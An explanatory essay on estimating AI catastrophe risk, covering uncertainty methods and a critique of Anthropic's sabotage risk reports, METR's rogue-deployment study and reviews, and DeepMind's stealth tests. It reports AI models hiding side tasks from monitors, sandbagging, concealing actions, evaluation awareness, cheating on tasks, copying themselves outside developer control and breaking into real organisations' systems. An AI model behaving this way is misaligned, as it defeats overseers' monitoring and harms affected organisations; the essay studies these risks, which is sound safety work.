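The risk given a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose that nine flaws in ten are harmless and leave the risk at one in a million, while in the remaining case the model has covert capabilities and the risk is one in a hundred. The average risk given a flaw is then about one in a thousand. Readers who disagree with this figure can say whether they doubt the share of harmless flaws or the risk from covert capabilities.

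An analyst can also work backwards from an acceptable level of harm, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason for such confidence and called for further analysis. Their conclusion depends on ignoring any independent reason to think physics experiments are safe, and a critic could fairly object that many earlier experiments provide one.

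### Spreading uncertainty over several steps

A well-structured argument can still have very uncertain inputs. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* examines this problem using a survey of 42 people, mostly readers of online forums about AI risk and related subjects. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's premises and assuming that AGI exists. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe.

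Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a risk of 1.6%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

A single low answer is enough to make the product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it, because no step can be more than 100% likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. The full range of results looks quite different:

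| Steps at 20% | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 64 | 100% | 1.6 points |
| One | 6 in 64 | 20% | 1.9 points |
| Two | 15 in 64 | 4% | 0.9 points |
| Three or more | 42 in 64 | 0.8% or less | 0.3 points |

Spreading out the inputs lowers the median risk to 0.8% but leaves the mean at 4.7%, because when the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. About 11% of the worlds account for nearly three-quarters of the mean.

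Expected harm uses the mean, because a person who has to decide now doesn't know which world is real and can't ignore the few very dangerous ones. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the 4.7% mean gives about 370 million expected deaths, while the median would give 64 million.

The mean in Bates's simulations was just under 10%, about six times the headline figure of 1.6%. It was lower than the original 18.7% because the 18.7% came from averaging each step's answers as odds, which gave higher figures than ordinary averages would have. Spreading out the answers did not cause the drop.

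The median still suggests that research into which kind of world we live in could be very valuable, since most worlds might need few precautions and a few might need extreme ones. Bates recommends such research and says the most useful question is whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Bates also takes the low headline figure seriously, comparing a 1.6% risk to donating bone marrow with a 1.6% chance of dying, which most people would think about very carefully.

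There are three serious objections to the model. One is that it mixes different people's answers as though they were unrelated, but someone pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. As in the earlier example of the dangerous and safe worlds, ignoring this link makes the mean too low. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Keeping each survey respondent's answers together raises the mean from just under 10% to about 17%, although the geometric mean rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

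The model's structure is also uncertain. It has a single sequence of steps and assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%. Bates tried a shorter, four-step version, which barely changed the geometric mean, but this doesn't test for routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

Finally, the spread of answers in a survey can differ from the spread of risks that the evidence supports. Forty-two forum readers might all be too worried, or all have overlooked the same danger. Bates acknowledges that the result describes what this community believes.

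### Six levels of detail

An analyst doesn't always need thousands of simulations. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels at which people treat uncertainty. The examples here concern a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard and how it could arise | A model could copy itself to outside computers |
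| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | The copies kill everyone |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on the harm | The copies kill up to a million people |
| 3 | A best estimate | The developer stops the attempt and nobody dies |
| 4 | One risk curve | A 0.6% chance of over 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of over a billion |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | One such curve for each plausible set of assumptions |

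Level 0 is enough if a precaution costs almost nothing. A worst case can justify a precaution, but it doesn't help in choosing between two hazards that might both kill everyone. Plausible upper bounds avoid the most far-fetched cases, but people disagree about what is plausible. A best estimate is most misleading for rare catastrophes, because the most likely outcome is usually that nothing happens.

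A risk curve gives the probability that harm will exceed each possible level. At level 4 the analyst averages over all the uncertainty to get one curve, and at level 5 keeps the curves separate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that oversight works and a 10% chance that the model can evade it:

| Deaths | Chance if oversight works | Chance if the model evades it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
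| More than 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| More than 1 million | 0.01% | 2% | 0.21% |
| More than 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.10% |

The average is enough to calculate expected harm, but the separate curves can help a developer decide what to investigate. They differ by a factor of 10,000 for the largest disasters, so a better test of whether the model can evade oversight could change the estimate far more than additional data on ordinary failures.

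Paté-Cornell argues that expected harm is not enough for decision-makers who give extra weight to extreme losses, and that an analysis must include such losses even when they look improbable. An analyst who leaves one out should say so.

### Belief, plausibility and imprecise probability

The weights of 90% and 10% may themselves be little more than guesses. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

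Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. A person has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and has not seen the other three. Three figures describe the chance of rolling a star:

- Belief is the share that the evidence definitely supports. One face in six has a star, so it is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is the share that the evidence does not rule out. Only two faces are known to be blank, so it is 4/6, or about 67%.
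- A probability based on the faces seen so far is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen faces. For an AI risk, an expert can divide 100% into evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. An expert who assigns 2% to C, 38% to N and 60% to I has a Belief of 2% and a Plausibility of 62%. Lohn converts these figures into a probability by leaving out I and calculating C / (C + N), which gives 5% in this example.

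This may help explain why people disagree. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief, 0.05%. The sceptics might assign 49.95% to evidence against catastrophe and 50% to ignorance, while the concerned group might assign 0.15% and 99.8%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups for these figures. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

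The result also depends heavily on the formula. If the ignorance were instead split equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' figures would give a probability of about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to twofold. The method doesn't specify how to treat the ignorance when converting Belief into probability, so anyone doing the conversion has to choose.

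Combining experts' estimates raises the same problem. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. Two common rules for combining their estimates are Dempster's, which removes the conflict between them and rescales the rest, and Yager's, which counts the conflict as ignorance.

| How to treat the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
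|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| As evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| As evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| As evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| As evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two starting figures produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who have read the same research. Lohn suggests a rule similar to averaging for experts who share evidence, but admits that the choice of rule can lead to paradoxical results. People have also had less practice judging Belief than probability. These problems make the arithmetic less useful than the two extra questions, which require an expert to say whether a 5% estimate reflects strong evidence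 of safety or almost no evidence.

A simpler option is to give an imprecise probability, which is a range such as 0.1% to 5%, without claiming that any value in it is more likely than another. For a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, this range means 8 million to 400 million expected deaths. An analyst who can't defend the 90% and 10% weights could likewise report the two risk curves as lower and upper bounds, which statisticians call a probability box. Neither method determines which value to act on, so the analyst also needs a rule for making decisions under ambiguity.

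### Ranges or single figures

A range shows how much the estimate might change. Two developers might both report a mean risk of 0.1%, one because it has years of relevant data and the other because it thinks the risk could be almost zero or as high as 1%. The second developer has much more to gain from further research. A range can also show that the uncertainty doesn't affect a decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.01%, and the whole range lies above that, the developer doesn't need an exact number to decide. Touzet and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty explicitly for AI risks, along with any dependence between events.

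Ranges have drawbacks too. A developer who publishes a range from 0.0001% to 10% can hardly ever be wrong, but readers learn little from it. Some readers may take the midpoint, about 5%, as the best guess, and others may notice only the end that suits them. Lohn objects that a full probability distribution often imposes a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence doesn't justify.

A range can also give false reassurance if it is too narrow, as the range in the 1975 reactor study was. Varying the inputs of a flawed argument produces a range around the wrong answer, so the range has to allow for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong.

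The best practice is to publish both the mean and a range. The mean is enough for a single decision based on expected harm, but governments and developers make many decisions over time and need to know what could change the estimate and by how much.

### A format for reporting the estimate

A useful report gives a central estimate, a range, the main assumptions and the observations that would change the estimate. In an example with invented numbers, a developer's argument gives a risk of one in a million. The developer thinks the chance of a flaw in the argument is either 1% or 10%, and the risk given a flaw is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The developer considers the two values in each pair equally likely, which makes four equally likely combinations.

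| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Sabotage by one named model, over the next six months, leads to more than a million deaths |
| Central estimate | Mean of about 280 in a million (median about 56 in a million) |
| Range | 2 to 1,001 in a million, across the four combinations |
| Main assumptions | Monitors can read the model's plans, tests resemble real opportunities for sabotage, and no important pathway is missing |
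| Would raise it | Reviewers find a serious flaw in the argument, or the model hides an action from its monitors |
| Would lower it | Independent reviewers repeat the analysis and find no serious flaw |

The report should specify whether the central estimate is a mean or a median, because in this example the mean is five times higher. It should also estimate how much each possible observation would change the estimate. If reviewers found a serious flaw, the mean would rise to about 0.5%, the average risk given a flaw, which is 18 times the original mean. If reviewers who would catch 90% of serious flaws found none, the mean would fall to about 30 in a million.

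*A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that, for policymakers, much of the value of forecasting catastrophes comes from identifying their precursors, and that the exact probabilities matter less. Precursors are easy to dismiss when nobody has agreed in advance what they would mean. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the 2010 BP oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. It followed several near misses, but the crew hoped that a well that had not yet failed catastrophically would not do so on their watch.

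## How a developer reaches a "very low" or "low" rating

Each of Anthropic's risk reports makes several claims about the models and their safeguards, and argues from these to a verbal rating rather than a mean and a range. Between October 2025 and August 2026 the rating for misalignment moved by one grade, but the argument behind it changed a good deal. At first Anthropic relied heavily on its model being too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. As the models improved, the argument came to depend more on the narrower claim that they could not hide what they were doing.

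### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low, though not quite negligible. Three claims about Opus 4 carried most of the argument:

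1. It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The evidence for the first claim included ordinary mistakes. Anthropic (2025) reported that Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would probably fail at plans with many steps often enough for someone to notice.

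For the second claim, Anthropic ran three tests. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned at length, it never managed to keep the side task out of its reasoning. The second test asked the model to do machine learning research badly on purpose. Its work was generally either sabotaged obviously enough for a monitor to catch or too good to count as sabotaged. The third test measured how well the model could plan around oversight in a simplified setting, and the model did extremely poorly under the conditions closest to real use.

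Anthropic was not confident that these tests had shown the best Opus 4 could do, and thought better instructions might have raised its scores noticeably. Any argument from inability has this weakness, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did not find the right instructions.

The third claim was based on an audit for dangerous goals and on monitoring of the model in use. The exception was that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated situations.

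Anthropic also asked of each claim whether the model could be faking. Its answer for the first claim is fairly convincing. Opus 4 would have had to pretend to be clumsy despite heavy training to perform well, and doing so would have reduced its access, because people give less responsibility to a model that makes mistakes. Reliability had also improved gradually from one model to the next. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have gone from real incompetence to skilful faking without anyone seeing the stage in between.

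The three claims gave strong reassurance about long, secretive plans but less about one-off actions, so Anthropic also examined nine pathways separately. It was least able to rule out the pathway in which a model leaks company secrets to damage its developer. That pathway was also the furthest from a catastrophe, and the later reports drop it, leaving eight.

Anthropic acknowledged that the pilot's argument might not hold for long, because it expected models in the fairly near future to be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards. While outside reviewers were still working on the pilot, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed levels of evaluation awareness that the company described as warning signs. The pilot's conclusion does not cover either model.

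### The report of February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. The claim that the model was too clumsy to be dangerous had therefore become weaker. Anthropic built the new argument from four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
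- An alignment assessment, meaning a broad set of tests for misaligned behaviour, found no such goals.
- The model could not have undermined that assessment.
- The model had limited ability to do complex reasoning without writing it down, or to complete long software projects.

The third claim is about the evidence rather than the harm. If it is false, the second claim provides very little assurance, because a model that can undermine an assessment can also pass it. Anthropic then took into account its security controls and internal monitoring, and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

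According to the February report, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people reviewed and reworked everything a model did and the model could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and on how closely anyone watched them. A developer could move from the first situation towards the second just by trusting its models with more work, and the rating would have to rise even if the models' behaviour stayed the same.

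In April Anthropic published an update for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected customers. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively concealed what they did. The company judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions, but it was less sure of that four months later.

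### The August 2026 argument

The August report sets out the argument as a formula. It starts from eight pathways by which a misaligned model might raise the risk of a disaster:

1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It leaves hidden weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use.
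4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and operates there.
6. It keeps running inside the developer's own systems without permission.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions within major governments.

Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

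The last part covers cases where a person or another AI system makes a model misaligned on purpose. Anthropic calls this risk low because doing so undetected would be hard and few people would have a motive. It also expects little risk from pathways missing from its list, mainly because its staff looked carefully for others. That search cannot rule out pathways that nobody has thought of.

Most of the report deals with the first part, misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic splits it by type:

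- Known misalignment is the kind that people have already seen in the models.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment is severe, has escaped detection and affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is also severe and undetected, but appears only in particular situations.

The risk from each type is the product of three factors:

risk = P × H × U

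P is the probability that misalignment of this type occurs. H is the catastrophic harm to expect if it does occur and nothing stops it. U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic gives most of the factors a grade in words:

| Type of misalignment | P (occurs) | H (expected harm) | U (fraction unmitigated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
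| Unknown context-dependent | Low, taken together with H | Low, taken together with P | Low |

The risk in each row is rated low for a different reason. Known misalignment certainly exists, so the case for low risk has to be that it does little harm. A pervasively misaligned model might do enormous harm, and Anthropic is only moderately confident of stopping it, so the case for low risk depends almost entirely on such a model being very unlikely to exist.

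#### Known misalignment

Anthropic's models have cheated on tasks and taken harmful actions to complete them. The company finds this concerning but not catastrophic. It thinks this happens because the models try too hard to do what they were asked, and it has seen no sign of a hidden aim.

It makes an exception for diffuse sandbagging, the first pathway, which is inherently hard to detect. If a model does slightly worse research than it could, its record looks much the same as that of a model doing its best. Anthropic argues that sandbagging alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that there is some chance of catching it.

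#### Unknown pervasive misalignment

Four lines of evidence support the "very low" in the second row. Their individual grades are weaker than the grade they produce together:

| Evidence | How likely it makes unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Earlier, similarly trained models showed no sign of it | Unlikely |
| Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved in ways that were easy to spot | Somewhat unlikely |
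| The training of the present models gives little reason to expect it | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment did not find it | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being pervasively misaligned, or odds of 1 to 9. It then passes three tests, each of which a well-behaved model is five times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Each pass divides the odds of misalignment by five, so three passes bring them to 1 to 1,125, or a probability of about 0.09%.

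But if the three tests would all miss the same kind of misalignment, they provide no more evidence than one test. The odds are then 1 to 45, and the probability is about 2%, more than 20 times higher than if the tests were independent. If the model could reliably fool all three tests, passing them provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

#### Unknown context-dependent misalignment

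Similar evidence supports the low grade for context-dependent misalignment, but it is weaker because a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and it thinks present models are not yet capable enough. This argument is what remains of the pilot's first claim, and it will weaken as models improve.

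#### Mitigation

Anthropic's oversight combines monitors that review the models' activity afterwards with measures that block some actions in advance, such as restricted computing environments and checks on code changes. For harm that people could still reverse, other than sandbagging, the company argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, and that many of these would happen where a monitor could see them. It concludes that the monitors would probably catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then probably be able to prevent the harm.

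The number of attempts does most of the work. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being caught, independently of the rest, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is

1 − 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.99996, or almost certain

The argument does not cover threats where a single success would be enough, so Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately. It expects such harm to come mainly from a model that copies itself outside Anthropic's systems or keeps running without permission, and thinks it could probably intervene in time. The attempts also may not be independent, because a monitor that misses one kind of action will probably miss it every time.

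Anthropic is less confident about customers' use of its models, which it can oversee less directly. It rates catastrophic harm from that use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, but it also considers such harm less likely to arise than harm from its own internal use, because customers use the models less often and with more caution.

### Why covert capabilities matter most

Anthropic's first claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the factors in the formula depend on this claim, although the formula does not include it. Anthropic treats the fact that it has not observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if misalignment would leave traces. The mitigation factors depend on the same assumption, because staff cannot respond to something that no monitor has noticed.

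The following table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the claim is false. H is measured in catastrophes, so an H of 10% means a one in ten chance of catastrophe if nothing intervenes. The middle column assumes that models cannot hide misaligned behaviour. The last column assumes they can, so safeguards stop nothing and the reassuring evidence about unknown misalignment loses much or all of its value.

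| Type of misalignment | Models cannot hide it (P × H × U) | Models can hide it (P × H × U) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% = 10 in a million | 100% × 0.01% × 100% = 100 in a million |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.1% × 10% × 50% = 50 in a million | 10% × 10% × 100% = 10,000 in a million |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% × 0.1% × 10% = 10 in a million | 50% × 0.1% × 100% = 500 in a million |
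| Total | 70 in a million | 10,600 in a million |

The total is about 150 times higher in the last column. If there is a 1% chance that models have strong covert capabilities, the overall risk is

0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 10,600 ≈ 175 in a million

and about 60% of it comes from that 1% chance. If the chance is 10%, the overall risk is about 1,100 in a million. Anthropic's word for the chance is "unlikely", which in ordinary English could mean either. On these figures, a developer would learn far more from narrowing down that one probability than from refining any other input.

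The evidence for the claim can't be clean records, or the argument is circular. One source of evidence is tests like those in the pilot, which instruct a model to hide a task and measure how often it succeeds. These tests are informative as long as the model is really trying. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review may find errors in the reasoning, but it cannot settle whether the claim is true, because a model able to deceive its developers could also write a reassuring review.

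### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of the recent break-ins during hacking tests, but wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Two weeks after the report came out, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents accompanying earlier models, and the April update had mentioned the second. The incidents therefore revealed little new about the models' character, but they showed that these tendencies could lead to attacks on real organisations. This is a reason to expect more harm from known misalignment than Anthropic had assumed.

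Experiments with deliberately misaligned models had suggested that serious misalignment would not arise unless someone trained for it. Anthropic became less confident in that finding after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which also affected its argument about unknown misalignment.

The report lists four limitations, and each one threatens a different part of the case:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine most of the argument.
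- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so that experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it appears, and the alignment assessment would then mean less.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Axios noted that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of what its newest model, Model 2, could do than in the assessments in its earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Without tests that register improvements, it is hard to conclude that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

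Anthropic settled on "low" before it had reviewed the records of the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. The February rating also did not account for the fourth break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that break-in took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. Knowing about it might not have changed the rating, but the company did not learn of it for seven months, even though the model had made no reported effort to hide it.

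Anthropic published its assessment of the institute's test in October. That month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule of a new report every three to six months, the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

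### What the words mean in numbers

Anthropic said it did not attach a number to the pilot's rating because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason to avoid a single figure, but it does not rule out giving a range or separate estimates from several staff members.

In February the company graded four kinds of risk, again in words:

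| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The same report then calls the risks "low" for all of its priority threats, so "low" is both a grade above "very low" and a general term that includes it. Neither use shows how far apart the grades are, so a reader cannot tell whether the change in August meant that the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. The grades may also overlap, since Anthropic thought the August evidence could support either one.

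Multiplying the factors makes the ambiguity worse. For known misalignment, the formula is high × low × low. If "high" is close to 100% and "low" means 10%, the product is 1%. If "low" means 1%, the product is 0.01%. Two readers could accept every grade in the August report and still differ by a factor of 100 on one row of the table.

The formula is still useful because a reader who thinks the rating is too low can say which factor is wrong, and Anthropic can look for evidence about that factor. The grades are better for discussing where the risk comes from than for judging how large it is.

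### METR's study of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR instead examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could start a rogue deployment, in which they run without their developer's permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a summary by the linked-data site URIBurner (2026), METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make one highly robust.

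The three terms come from criminal investigations. A suspect without the means cannot have committed the crime, whatever the motive. The summary includes findings that bear on each:

- Means: agents could complete some tasks that take people more than two days. On a test of subverting oversight they scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.
- Motive: METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, and 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Cheating shows a willingness to break rules to finish a task, which is still a long way from a settled wish to escape control.
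- Opportunity: monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour, but in artificial scenarios, so the rate in real use could be quite different.

METR's study covers the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, most of which came after Anthropic's February report. Its conclusion is compatible with that report's "very low but not negligible" rating, though it sounds far more worrying, because the two assessed different things. METR asked whether something bad could begin, while Anthropic asked how much catastrophic harm to expect after allowing for everything that might stop it. A minimal rogue deployment that staff shut down within a day would count fully towards METR's finding but would barely affect Anthropic's rating.

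METR's framework lets analysts check each part with a separate kind of evidence, without estimating the size of a catastrophe. It also lets them compare companies, although a finding about four companies together does not show which has the weakest safeguards. But the study left out indirect undermining of human control, which seems to include several of Anthropic's pathways, such as corrupting safety research or training data, so METR's conclusion is no reason to be more or less worried about those pathways.

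### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind plans two layers of defence. Training and oversight are meant to produce an aligned model, and security measures such as monitoring and access controls are meant to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. These layers correspond roughly to P and U in Anthropic's formula.

For one assessment of misalignment, however, its researchers used a simpler argument. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues considered scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers would reject. They reasoned that to do severe harm this way, a model must be able to get around oversight and to understand its own situation well enough to plan. They wrote five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and argued that a model that fails them is almost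 certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

This approach avoids the hardest part of Anthropic's argument, which is determining the model's goals. It also gives a clear signal for when to stop relying on it, which is when a model starts to pass the tests. But it only addresses scheming. A test of stealth would not rule out a model attacking a real company after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that the company is fictional, because that model is not pursuing a secret aim.

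The argument also won't hold for long. The 2025 results apply to the models of that time, and by early 2026 agents were not far behind human experts on METR's test of subverting oversight. Once models have these abilities, a developer has to argue that the models will not use them or that safeguards would hold if they did. Either claim is harder to show than that a model has failed a test.

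## Why low ratings often lack justification

A risk may be low even if the published argument doesn't show that it is. The developer may have left out good evidence, or may just turn out to be right. A weak argument still matters when the rating is right, because the developer will probably use a similar one for its next, more capable model.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, in which AI systems take over research and development from people. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found that the report did not adequately support it, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research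 in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used inside the company. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the risk because of the sample size, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing researchers, which might also contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic proposed changes to the report, but in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

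### METR's five reviews

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The fourth, by Jurkovic and colleagues, directly addresses the August misalignment rating. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes that review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main reservation |
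|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low or very low | The models might hide misaligned aims without reasoning about it in writing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The alignment assessment may have missed misbehaviour |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | The report's evidence is inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Methodology |
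| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), graded its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue makes some claim meaningfully less certain, and a critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion. METR found nine minor issues, three significant issues and no critical ones. A previous version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them before it published the report.

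METR agreed with Anthropic's rating all five times. This is weaker confirmation than agreement from five independent reviewers, and METR sometimes relied on evidence from outside the argument it was reviewing. In May it relied partly on its own tests. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from public use, so its argument has to be good enough without it.

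### Rating words without numbers

People who agree on a phrase may disagree widely about the probability it stands for. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had meant. Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

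Words for small probabilities cause similar problems. In a 2004 study by Knapp, Raynor and Berry, heart patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of a drug estimated their chance of getting it at 18% on average. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means less than 1 in 1,000. Patients who saw the frequency as a number estimated 2.1% on average, which was still too high but much closer. A developer's "very low" might therefore alarm some readers too much and reassure others too much.

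Official scales do not agree either:

| Scale | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| European drug leaflets | Very rare | Less than 0.01% |

In August, Anthropic called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". On the probability scale used by intelligence analysts, that would mean a chance of at least 1 in 20 that its models had a severe hidden flaw, which few people would accept as a basis for a low rating. Even METR's first review was inconsistent, describing the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" later.

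Anthropic left out numbers because its staff could not agree on a precise probability. The company could still print a range beside each word, such as "very low (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000)". Defining the words once in an appendix is less effective. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested sentences from climate reports and found that readers often interpreted the words differently from the official definitions, even when they had those definitions available. Their interpretations came closer to the definitions when the range appeared in the sentence.

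### Bands that hide large differences

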